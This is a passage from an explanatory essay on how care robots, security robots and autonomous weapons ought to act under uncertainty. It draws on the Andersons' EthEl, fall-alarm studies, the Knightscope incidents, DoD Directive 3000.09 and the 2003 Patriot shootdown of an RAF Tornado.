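All these figures concern damage to the robot. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a falling person protects the head and may sacrifice an arm, whereas a commercial robot goes out of service if any part breaks. Meng and colleagues trained their controller to protect the robot's head and hands above all, and on the real robot it turned the hands up and away from the ground. If a hand were steadying a patient, the same movement could pull the patient over. Even the reduced contact force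 on whatever the robot lands on is 1,279 N, about the weight of 130 kg.

The warning time is also too short for a frail person to get clear. With the researchers' preferred setting, the software predicted a fall 0.41 seconds before impact, in which someone walking at 0.8 m/s covers 33 cm. Other settings gave more warning but more false alarms:

| Warning before impact | Stable moments misclassified as falls | Average time between errors at 50 checks a second |
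|---|---|---|
| 0.29 s | 0.04% | 50 s |
| 0.41 s | 0.06% | 33 s |
| 0.70 s | 0.16% | 13 s |

The last column applies the simulated error rates to continuous walking. Separate false alarms would be much rarer in ordinary use, because errors tend to come in clusters and the simulated robot was under constant disturbance. The real robot had no false alarms when the researchers pushed it gently. Still, a false alarm makes the robot drop to the ground, which only interrupts its work if it is walking alone but may break a person's hip if they are on its arm. For care work, the controller would need training with a person in the simulation and a penalty for hurting them. Until then, a wide wheeled base that stays up without power is better for a robot that supports people.

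### When a patient refuses medication

A reminder robot has to decide how hard to press a patient who says no. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson describe a rule for this that a computer learned from examples. They started with a doctor whose patient refuses a treatment. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The choice involves the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, prevent harm and do good. Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for strong fulfilment.

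In one example, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands the consequences, and the complications he risks are unlikely to be severe.

| Option | Autonomy | Preventing harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Adding the scores gives 0 for accepting the refusal and +1 for trying again. But according to Anderson and Anderson, medical ethicists would accept the refusal, so a plain sum gives the wrong answer. The expected-cost rule has the same difficulty because it does not separately account for a person's right to decide.

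The learning software therefore looked for conditions under which one option beats another, instead of comparing totals. For each case, it subtracted the scores of one option from those of the other. It started with a rule that any option beats any other, then added conditions until the rule favored the ethicists' choice in every training case and never favored the option they rejected. Training on four of the 18 possible cases of this kind was enough for the software to find a rule that also gave the accepted answer in the other 14. Under this rule, the doctor should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit.

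If the man refused the same antibiotic because a fever had confused him, his refusal would not be fully autonomous and he would risk some harm, so the doctor should try again.

Anderson and Anderson used the rule in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medication. For each medicine, a doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm from missing it and how many hours that harm takes to develop. The doctor also enters the greatest benefit that could be lost and how many hours that loss takes. The scores then change as time passes. If a missed dose does its full harm after two hours, EthEl reminds the patient sooner than if the harm takes a day. If the patient ignores the reminders and the stakes become high enough, EthEl notifies the doctor or another overseer.

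In EthEl, notifying the overseer replaces trying again, but the two are not quite the same. A nurse would probably want to know that a patient had stopped taking a heart drug, even if the patient had decided this with a clear head and nobody meant to dispute it. Telling the nurse affects the patient's privacy but leaves the decision with the patient.

The rule also depends on information the robot may not have. Someone has to judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which is often the hardest question at the bedside. A woman with mild dementia may be confused about the date but clear that the tablets make her sick. The computer learned how ethicists weigh the scores, but not how to assign them. The 14 correct answers are also only modest evidence, because all 18 cases involve the same three duties and the same two options.

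Anderson and Anderson acknowledge the narrow range of cases. They argue that machines should act only where ethicists agree on the right behaviour, even if this rules out some uses. This principle is sensible when a company is deciding whether to sell a robot, but it is less helpful once the robot is in use, because doing nothing is also a choice, and ethicists may dispute it. Chen, Arkin and colleagues start from the lack of an agreed moral theory and have the robot draw on cases from several theories (*Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*).

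A later version of the Andersons' system covers more of a care robot's daily work. In a presentation, Anderson and Anderson (2017) listed seven duties, including keeping commitments, respecting autonomy, preventing harm and preventing immobility. The robot's inputs include a refused medication, persistent immobility and an ignored warning, and it can remind, engage, warn or notify. It can also recharge, because it can't call anyone if its battery is empty. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports running the approach in simulation and on a real robot.

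The public seems to want robots to be cautious about forcing care on people. In four experiments with 2,150 participants in total, Laakasuo and colleagues presented written scenarios in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants accepted forced medication less from a robot nurse than from a human one, and they preferred nurses of either kind who respected the patient's wishes. Because the scenarios were about force, they are little help in deciding whether a robot may remind someone a third time or call their daughter.

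### Why a long time on the floor matters

A person on the floor who doesn't answer has neither accepted nor refused help. The best evidence on what happens after a fall is *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008), which followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, 265 times in total, and they were alone in 82% of the falls. Four in five of those who fell were unable to get up without help at least once, and 20 of them (30%) lay on the floor for an hour or more.

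Long periods on the floor can cause pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia and pneumonia. After adjustment for age, sex and mobility, people who had lain on the floor for an hour or more had about four times the odds of a serious injury and of a hospital admission because of a fall. Part of this link is probably due to injuries, such as a broken hip, that keep people on the floor. With only 20 people, the estimates are also very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for hospital admission is 1.3 to 12.3.

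Most participants had a pendant or a bell in the room to call for help. In 141 falls, the person was alone, couldn't get up and had an alarm, but in 113 of these the person did not use it. Thirty-eight of the 141 falls left the person on the floor for more than an hour, and in 37 of those the person had not used the alarm. Of the 28 falls in which the person did use it, only one or perhaps two led to such a long wait. In one of these, a woman took over an hour to crawl round her bed to the bell.

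Their reasons varied. One woman had taken her pendant off for the night and lay on the floor until morning, when she got the attention of someone delivering a newspaper. A man's pendant failed after a power cut. Another woman was wearing hers but didn't use it "for fear of being taken into hospital", and others wanted to get up by themselves. People with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of lying on the floor for a long time, probably because they were least likely to call for help.

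This is a strong argument for a device that can call without the person's help, and Fleming and Brayne suggested automatic fall detectors for people with cognitive impairment. But comparing people who used their alarms with people who didn't exaggerates the benefit, because someone who can press a button is often in a better state than someone who can't. An automatic call would also have overridden the wishes of the woman who feared hospital.

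### Why most fall alarms would be false

An automatic detector can be good at recognising falls and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a person falls once in 200 days, that the detector notices 95% of falls, and that it gives one false alarm every ten days, perhaps when someone drops into an armchair. Over 200 days, it gives an average of 0.95 real alarms and 20 false ones. The share of real alarms is

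0.95 / (0.95 + 20) = 4.5%

A telecare centre with 1,000 such customers would get about 105 alarms a day, fewer than five of them real. Halving the number of false alarms would raise the share of real alarms to 8.7%, far more than detecting every fall, which would raise it only to 4.8%.

Laboratory results are a poor guide to either number. Volunteers typically fall on purpose, onto mats, and are usually much younger than the people who will use the device. A 92-year-old who slides slowly off the edge of a bed may produce a very different signal. A short test also can't show how often a detector gives false alarms during months of ordinary life with grandchildren, pets and dropped walking sticks.

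### Asking first, then calling

The simplest way for a robot to check an alarm before calling anyone is to ask the person if they are fine. Suppose that 95% of people who have not fallen say yes within a minute, and that 10% of people who have fallen do the same. The robot calls for help in all other cases. Over 200 days, it makes 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 justified calls and 20 × 0.05 = 1 unnecessary one. Nearly half of its calls are now justified, and the carer gets about two calls instead of 21.

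A default with several stages might look like this:

| Time since the possible fall | What the robot does if nobody has answered |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | asks whether the person is all right |
| 30 seconds | moves into view, asks again more loudly, and says that it will call |
| 1 minute | calls a carer or telecare centre and opens a voice line |
| 5 minutes | calls an ambulance if no human has taken charge |

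The robot should skip the stages and call for help immediately if the person asks for an ambulance or is clearly not breathing. Otherwise, the first waits can be short because most people who are fine will answer quickly. An extra minute adds little to the harm of lying on the floor, which builds up over an hour or more, but it matters a great deal if the person's heart has stopped.

The robot can ask people to get up and then check whether they do, which would catch some of the 10% who say they are fine when they aren't. In two-thirds of the falls in Cambridge, the person needed help to stand. If someone says they are fine but is still on the floor ten minutes later, the robot has good reason to ask again.

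How fast help arrives depends mostly on how quickly staff respond. *Fall incidents unraveled* analysed video of 26 real falls by three frail older people whose alarms went to care staff. When they used an alarm, they took 70 seconds on average to call (range 15 to 224). Staff took a further 8 minutes on average to respond, and 33 minutes in the slowest case. A robot that called after a minute of silence would call only about ten seconds sooner, on average, than someone able to press a button.

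The robot could save far more time for people who fall alone and do not use an alarm. They spent an average of 28 minutes on the floor, compared with 11 minutes for people who used one, though the difference was not statistically significant because only five falls were in the first group. In both groups, the help came from staff nearby. For a person living alone, a telecare centre has to answer the call and find a neighbour or relative who is free, who then has to travel. If answering takes one minute, finding someone takes two and travel takes ten, help arrives about 14 minutes after the fall, including the minute the robot takes before calling. Meanwhile, the robot can keep the voice line open, turn on the lights and unlock the door.

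### What researchers have tested in homes

The oldest technology has the best evidence from daily life:

| Device or method | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|
| Pendants and call bells | private homes, sheltered housing and care homes, for a year |
| Staff response to call alarms | 26 filmed falls by three people |
| The Andersons' rules for reminding and notifying | written cases, simulation and a real robot |
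| Controlled falling by humanoids | simulation and robots in test conditions |

The Cambridge results date from 2008, and detectors have changed since then. People's reasons for not using an alarm have probably changed less, because fear of hospital and pride in getting up unaided have little to do with the device. A home trial of a care robot would therefore need to record how often people switch it off or tell it not to call, as well as how many falls it detects.

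### Protecting someone who doesn't want help

People who want the robot to call regardless can point out that those in most danger are often the least able to ask for help. A man with a head injury may insist that he is fine and lose consciousness an hour later. An unnecessary visit takes perhaps half an hour of a carer's time, while a missed fall may be fatal. The man can also still send the carer away after the robot calls, but nobody can undo a night on a cold floor. Refusing help for fear of hospital may even make admission more likely, if an early visit would have prevented the complications that lead to it.

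One argument for respecting a refusal of help is that a competent adult may refuse a doctor's treatment, and a robot has no more authority than a doctor. Wilson (2020) notes that most older adults prefer to take part in decisions about their health. They also have reason to fear being moved into care. Of 14 people in Cambridge who had been living outside care homes and had spent an hour or more on the floor, 5 moved into long-term care within a year. A robot that reports every stumble creates a record that relatives or officials could use to argue for such a move. Its cameras may also follow people into the bedroom and bathroom, where they have the most reason to want privacy.

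People can also get rid of a robot they don't trust. One woman in the Cambridge study refused a call alarm because she expected it to keep going off by mistake. She already avoided switching on her kitchen and bathroom lights for fear of pulling the alarm cord. Suppose a robot detects 95% of falls and always calls for help, but 40% of its users switch it off. It then gets help for 57% of all falls. A robot that detects the same share of falls but accepts clear refusals might call for only 85% of those it detects. If only 10% of its users switch it off, it gets help for 73% of all falls. The robot that always calls would do better only if fewer than about 23% of its users switched it off.

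Much of the conflict disappears if someone asks the person beforehand, while they are well. They can name the neighbour the robot should ring first, decide whether it may send pictures, and say how long it should wait before calling. A message such as "possible fall, no answer" is enough to bring a carer to the door, without live video of the bathroom. The robot should also distinguish silence from refusal, and call when the person doesn't answer, because they haven't asked to be left alone.

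Advance agreement is least useful when a person with dementia is lying on the floor and clearly refuses help. Under the Andersons' rule, the robot would challenge the refusal, because the person's refusal is probably not fully autonomous and some harm is likely. Ringing the neighbour the person once chose is a mild way to do that. Calling an ambulance straight away might be right if there is blood on the floor, but if the person has only slid off a chair, it could lead to the hospital stay they feared.

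## Security robots and weapons facing a suspected threat

A care robot that wrongly concludes someone has fallen wastes a carer's time, but when a security robot mistakes an innocent person for an intruder or attacker, the consequences depend on what the robot can do. Patrol robots in shopping centres and parks are generally unarmed. They watch, record and alert people, so their default actions mainly concern how they move and whom they call.

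### Two Knightscope robots

The Californian company Knightscope makes the K5, a wheeled patrol robot weighing 300 to 400 pounds (136 to 181 kg). The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) describes nearly 30 sensors and laser ranging devices that cover more than 300 feet (91 m). The robot's job is to alert the authorities to abnormal events and known criminals.

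In July 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot and a 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in California. The boy's mother said that the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and "did not stop" (Maxim, *Was This 300-Pound Robot Falsely Accused of Assault?*). She also said that it ran over his right foot, which swelled but was not broken, and that a security guard had told her the same robot had hurt another child days earlier (Fortune, 2016). Knightscope disputed her account, describing video in which the robot veers away and stops before the child runs into it and falls (KTVU, *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*). The company apologised for what it called a "freak accident", and the shopping centre took its robots off patrol.

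If the mother's account is right, the robot failed to detect a child beside it, which a sensor range of 300 feet does not rule out. If Knightscope's is right, the robot did roughly what passive safety requires, which is to be at rest when a collision happens. To stop before a toddler running towards it at 2 m/s reached it, a robot moving at 1.3 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² would have to start braking when the child was still 3.4 m away. A child can still fall over a stationary robot, so a padded base would help too. Under either account, a robot on a routine patrol loses almost nothing by stopping for every small child.

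In the second case, from 2019, a robot kept to its routine when somebody needed help. A Knightscope robot with the word "POLICE" on its body was patrolling a park in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, when a fight broke out in the car park. According to Gizmodo, a bystander, Cogo Guebara, pressed the robot's emergency button several times. A recorded voice asked her to step aside, and the robot continued along its programmed route, occasionally playing a message about keeping the park clean. Someone else called 911, and about 15 minutes later a woman was taken away on a stretcher with a bleeding cut on her head. The police chief told NBC News that the button was not yet connected to his department.

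The robot didn't injure anyone in Huntington Park, but anyone who relied on the button lost time they could have spent calling 911. Staying out of the fight was the right default for a heavy machine that couldn't separate two people, but it could have stopped nearby, filmed the fight and passed on the call with little risk to anybody. A patrol robot therefore needs separate defaults for moving and for calling for help, so that when in doubt it stops but still makes the call.

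An alarm also needs a fallback in case nobody receives it. If nobody acknowledges the alarm within ten seconds of someone pressing the button, the robot could announce that the call has failed and tell people to call 911 themselves. The operator should cover the button until it works.

### Why force needs a different default

When a car brakes for a shadow, it usually jolts its passengers and then continues the trip, but nobody can undo a shooting. Even pepper spray can seriously harm a person with asthma. The suspect may also be innocent, since a man running out of a shop could be a thief or just late for a bus.

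Under the same rule as for emergency braking, a robot should use force only if the probability of a real attack is greater than F / (F + M), where F is now the harm from using force on an innocent person and M is the harm that force would prevent. If a robot might kill one innocent person to save one victim, F and M are both 100 and the threshold is 50%, compared with 0.5% in the braking example. Anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it would set the threshold even higher.

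Even above the threshold, it is often better to keep watching. Suppose a remote operator thinks there is a 60% chance that a man in a car park is about to attack someone, and ten more seconds of video will show whether he is. Using force at once has an expected harm of 0.4 × 100 = 40. If a real attacker has a 2% chance per second of killing somebody, he has about an 18% chance of doing so within ten seconds, so watching has an expected harm of 0.6 × 0.18 × 100, or about 11. A human guard standing close to the man might have to decide sooner for their own safety, but the operator is in no danger and can watch for longer.

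False alarms are an even bigger problem here than for fall detectors, because real attacks are much rarer than falls. If cameras at a school check 2,000 people a day for weapons on 180 days a year, and wrongly flag one in 100,000, the school gets 3.6 false alarms a year. If an armed attack happens at a school once in 5,000 years, there are 18,000 false alarms for each real attack, even if the cameras detect every attack. If a person reviewing the video dismisses 99% of the false alarms, 180 still remain for each real attack. Such an alarm is a good reason to look, and perhaps to lock a door, but not to use force.

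### When waiting lets an attack succeed

The calculation reverses once a gunman is shooting. If the operator is 99% sure of what they see and the gunman has a 10% chance per second of killing somebody, watching for ten more seconds has an expected harm of about 64, while immediately using effective force has an expected harm of 1. Supporters of armed robots usually have such cases in mind, and it is hard to argue that a robot able to stop the gunman should wait.

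Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, keeps drones inside schools to stop gunmen, and Florida funded a trial in 2025. Human pilots in Austin control the drones. The company says they can reach a gunman within 15 seconds and incapacitate him within 60, using pepper rounds or by flying into him. These times are the company's targets, and a drill in which everyone knows who is playing the gunman is much easier than a real attack. In a corridor full of running pupils, the pilot may have to tell the attacker from a police officer or an armed guard.

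A drone can help without using force by showing the police which corridor the gunman is in and which exit is clear, and a mistake at that stage can usually be corrected. Lights, sirens and locked doors can also gain time, much as pulling over does for a car that is waiting for an answer. These measures still carry some risk, since a door that locks automatically can trap someone on the wrong side.

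### San Francisco's vote on police robots

In July 2016, after hours of stand-off, police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive charge that killed a gunman who had shot dead five officers. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let its police use robots in a similar way. The policy allowed this only if lives were in imminent danger, no other option would be enough, and a senior officer authorised it. A week later, after public protests, the board reversed its decision and sent the question back to a committee.

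Supporters wanted police to be able to kill with these robots in a mass shooting if officers could not approach. Opponents feared that police would come to use them this way in less extreme cases. The dispute was not about software deciding to kill, because people controlled the robots remotely. An officer facing an armed suspect may shoot in self-defence, but an operator in another room has no such reason and can keep negotiating. If the suspect is about to kill a hostage, however, acting is just as urgent even though the operator is safe.

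The conditions in the policy would have helped prevent hasty use, but meeting them would have taken time. If finding and briefing a senior officer took five minutes, the robot would be of little use against somebody who was already shooting. It would be more useful in a long stand-off like the one in Dallas, where there is also more time to find another way to end it.

### When an American weapon must stop or ask

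Military weapons can already select targets by themselves. The main US policy on them is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage (use force against) targets without further intervention by an operator.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, its default action is to end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack radar vehicles within a 10 km square for 20 minutes. If the drone has found none by then, it may not keep searching on its own. It can request operator input, but if the enemy is jamming its radio link, it must end the attack.

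The Department of Defense's 2012 version had a similar rule, but it required a weapon to "seek" input, while the current version requires it to "obtain" input. Both versions require the input before the weapon continues, so a lack of response never counts as permission. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the limit on area was new in 2023. He also notes that testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons behave this way but now only have to "provide sufficient confidence", a softer requirement.

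This default covers a weapon that has run out of time or strayed outside its area. It doesn't by itself stop a weapon that misidentifies a target with high confidence while within those limits. To prevent such errors, the directive relies on testing, training and a general requirement that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement doesn't mean that a person must approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* cites an army colonel who worked on defence against drones and mistakenly said in 2021 that the policy required a human to authorise each engagement.

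The US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. It exempts weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. This makes sense for an incoming rocket, which leaves little time to respond and has nobody in it. But an aircraft also counts as equipment, and it usually has a crew. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving key terms ambiguous and for allowing the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

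The Department of Defense also does not treat doing nothing as always safe. In its definition of failure, it says that reducing failures means bringing unintended engagements down to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, not "never engaging targets". A defensive weapon that never fired would not shoot down any friendly aircraft, but it would also fail to stop any missiles.

### Changes in 2026

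On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) also warned that an adversary might cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the military had deployed too hastily. That danger has no close equivalent in the standards for cars, because other drivers rarely try to make a car misjudge them.

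Congress is working on its own rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on the Senate's version, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate bill on human judgement and incident reporting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* explains that a House committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning. This could matter because software that lists targets can shape a decision long before anyone is asked to approve a shot.

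The 90 days ended on 3 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command for drones and robots that should start operating by October 2027. It mentions no new version of the directive, so the 2023 text may still apply. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

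### The Tornado over Kuwait, March 2003

The friendly fire that Gallego asked about has already happened with a human crew making the final decision. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

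The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew, who had about one minute to decide, fired in what they believed was self-defence.

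The board of inquiry found contributory causes in almost every part of the decision:

| Part of the decision | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification | The criteria came from anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were very broad. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. |
| Identification | The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of challenge. |
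| Training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little focus on recognising false alarms. |
| Communications | The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the US, so it contacted headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. |
| Airspace | The approach procedures did not take the Patriot batteries' positions into account. |

The board listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a cause, meaning that the crew who fired the missile were working apart from their headquarters, without a full picture of the airspace. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. But Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules themselves were not robust enough to protect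 friendly aircraft.

An illustrative calculation shows why the broad criteria mattered. Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every real anti-radiation missile, that 2% of them have a faulty transponder, and that 1% match the missile's flight profile. On average, 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.2 friendly aircraft meet both conditions for each real missile. If the system recognises 95% of real missiles, the chance that a track labelled as a missile is a friendly aircraft is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95), or 17%. With tighter criteria that only 0.1% of friendly aircraft match, the chance falls to 2%. With the broad criteria and only one real missile for every 10,000 friendly aircraft, it rises to 68%. A crew who know only that the track has met all the criteria cannot tell which case applies.

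The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew didn't know that, and if a real missile had been approaching, waiting could have killed them.

Similar errors followed in the same war. Two days later, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, and the following week another battery shot down a US Navy jet, according to a SpaceNews article. The article covers a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary. The review still called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", but it described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and called for more operator involvement and control.

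### What an operator's approval adds

Involving the operator more helps little if the operator only confirms what the screen shows. The Patriot crew saw a symbol that meant "missile" and had been trained to trust it. To refuse, they would have needed a reason to doubt the symbol, and most of the information that could have raised doubt was at headquarters.

Requiring operators to approve targets helps to the extent that they reject wrong targets more often than right ones. Suppose that 17% of the targets a system proposes are friendly aircraft and the rest are missiles. If hurried operators approve 99% of the missiles and 95% of the friendly aircraft, about 16% of the approved targets are still friendly. If a second source of information lets the operators cut their approvals of friendly aircraft to 30%, that share falls to 6%. An air force can measure these approval rates in drills by mixing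 false targets with real ones, which would also give crews the practice with false alarms that the Patriot crews lacked.

A weapon's default also matters when its operator doesn't respond in time. Under one arrangement, the weapon fires only if a person approves. Under another, it fires unless a person stops it. The directive allows this second arrangement for supervised defensive weapons. If the operator has 10 seconds to respond but needs 15 to understand the scene, the weapon holds fire under the first arrangement and shoots under the second, even though both nominally have a human "in the loop".

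Requiring approval is risky in a massed attack. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and each approval takes five seconds, the operator can approve shots at only 12 of them in that time. A ship's crew would reasonably prefer a weapon that fires unless they stop it, at least over open sea with no friendly aircraft nearby. The case for requiring approval is much stronger near an airfield or wherever the target may be a person.

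People can also exercise judgement before the emergency, when they have hours instead of seconds. A commander can restrict a weapon to a certain sector, tighten its criteria to match the threats actually present, and keep friendly aircraft out of its way. After the Tornado's loss, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every type of transponder failure. The RAF already had a procedure for flying home with a broken transponder, but the Tornado's crew had no way of knowing that theirs was broken.
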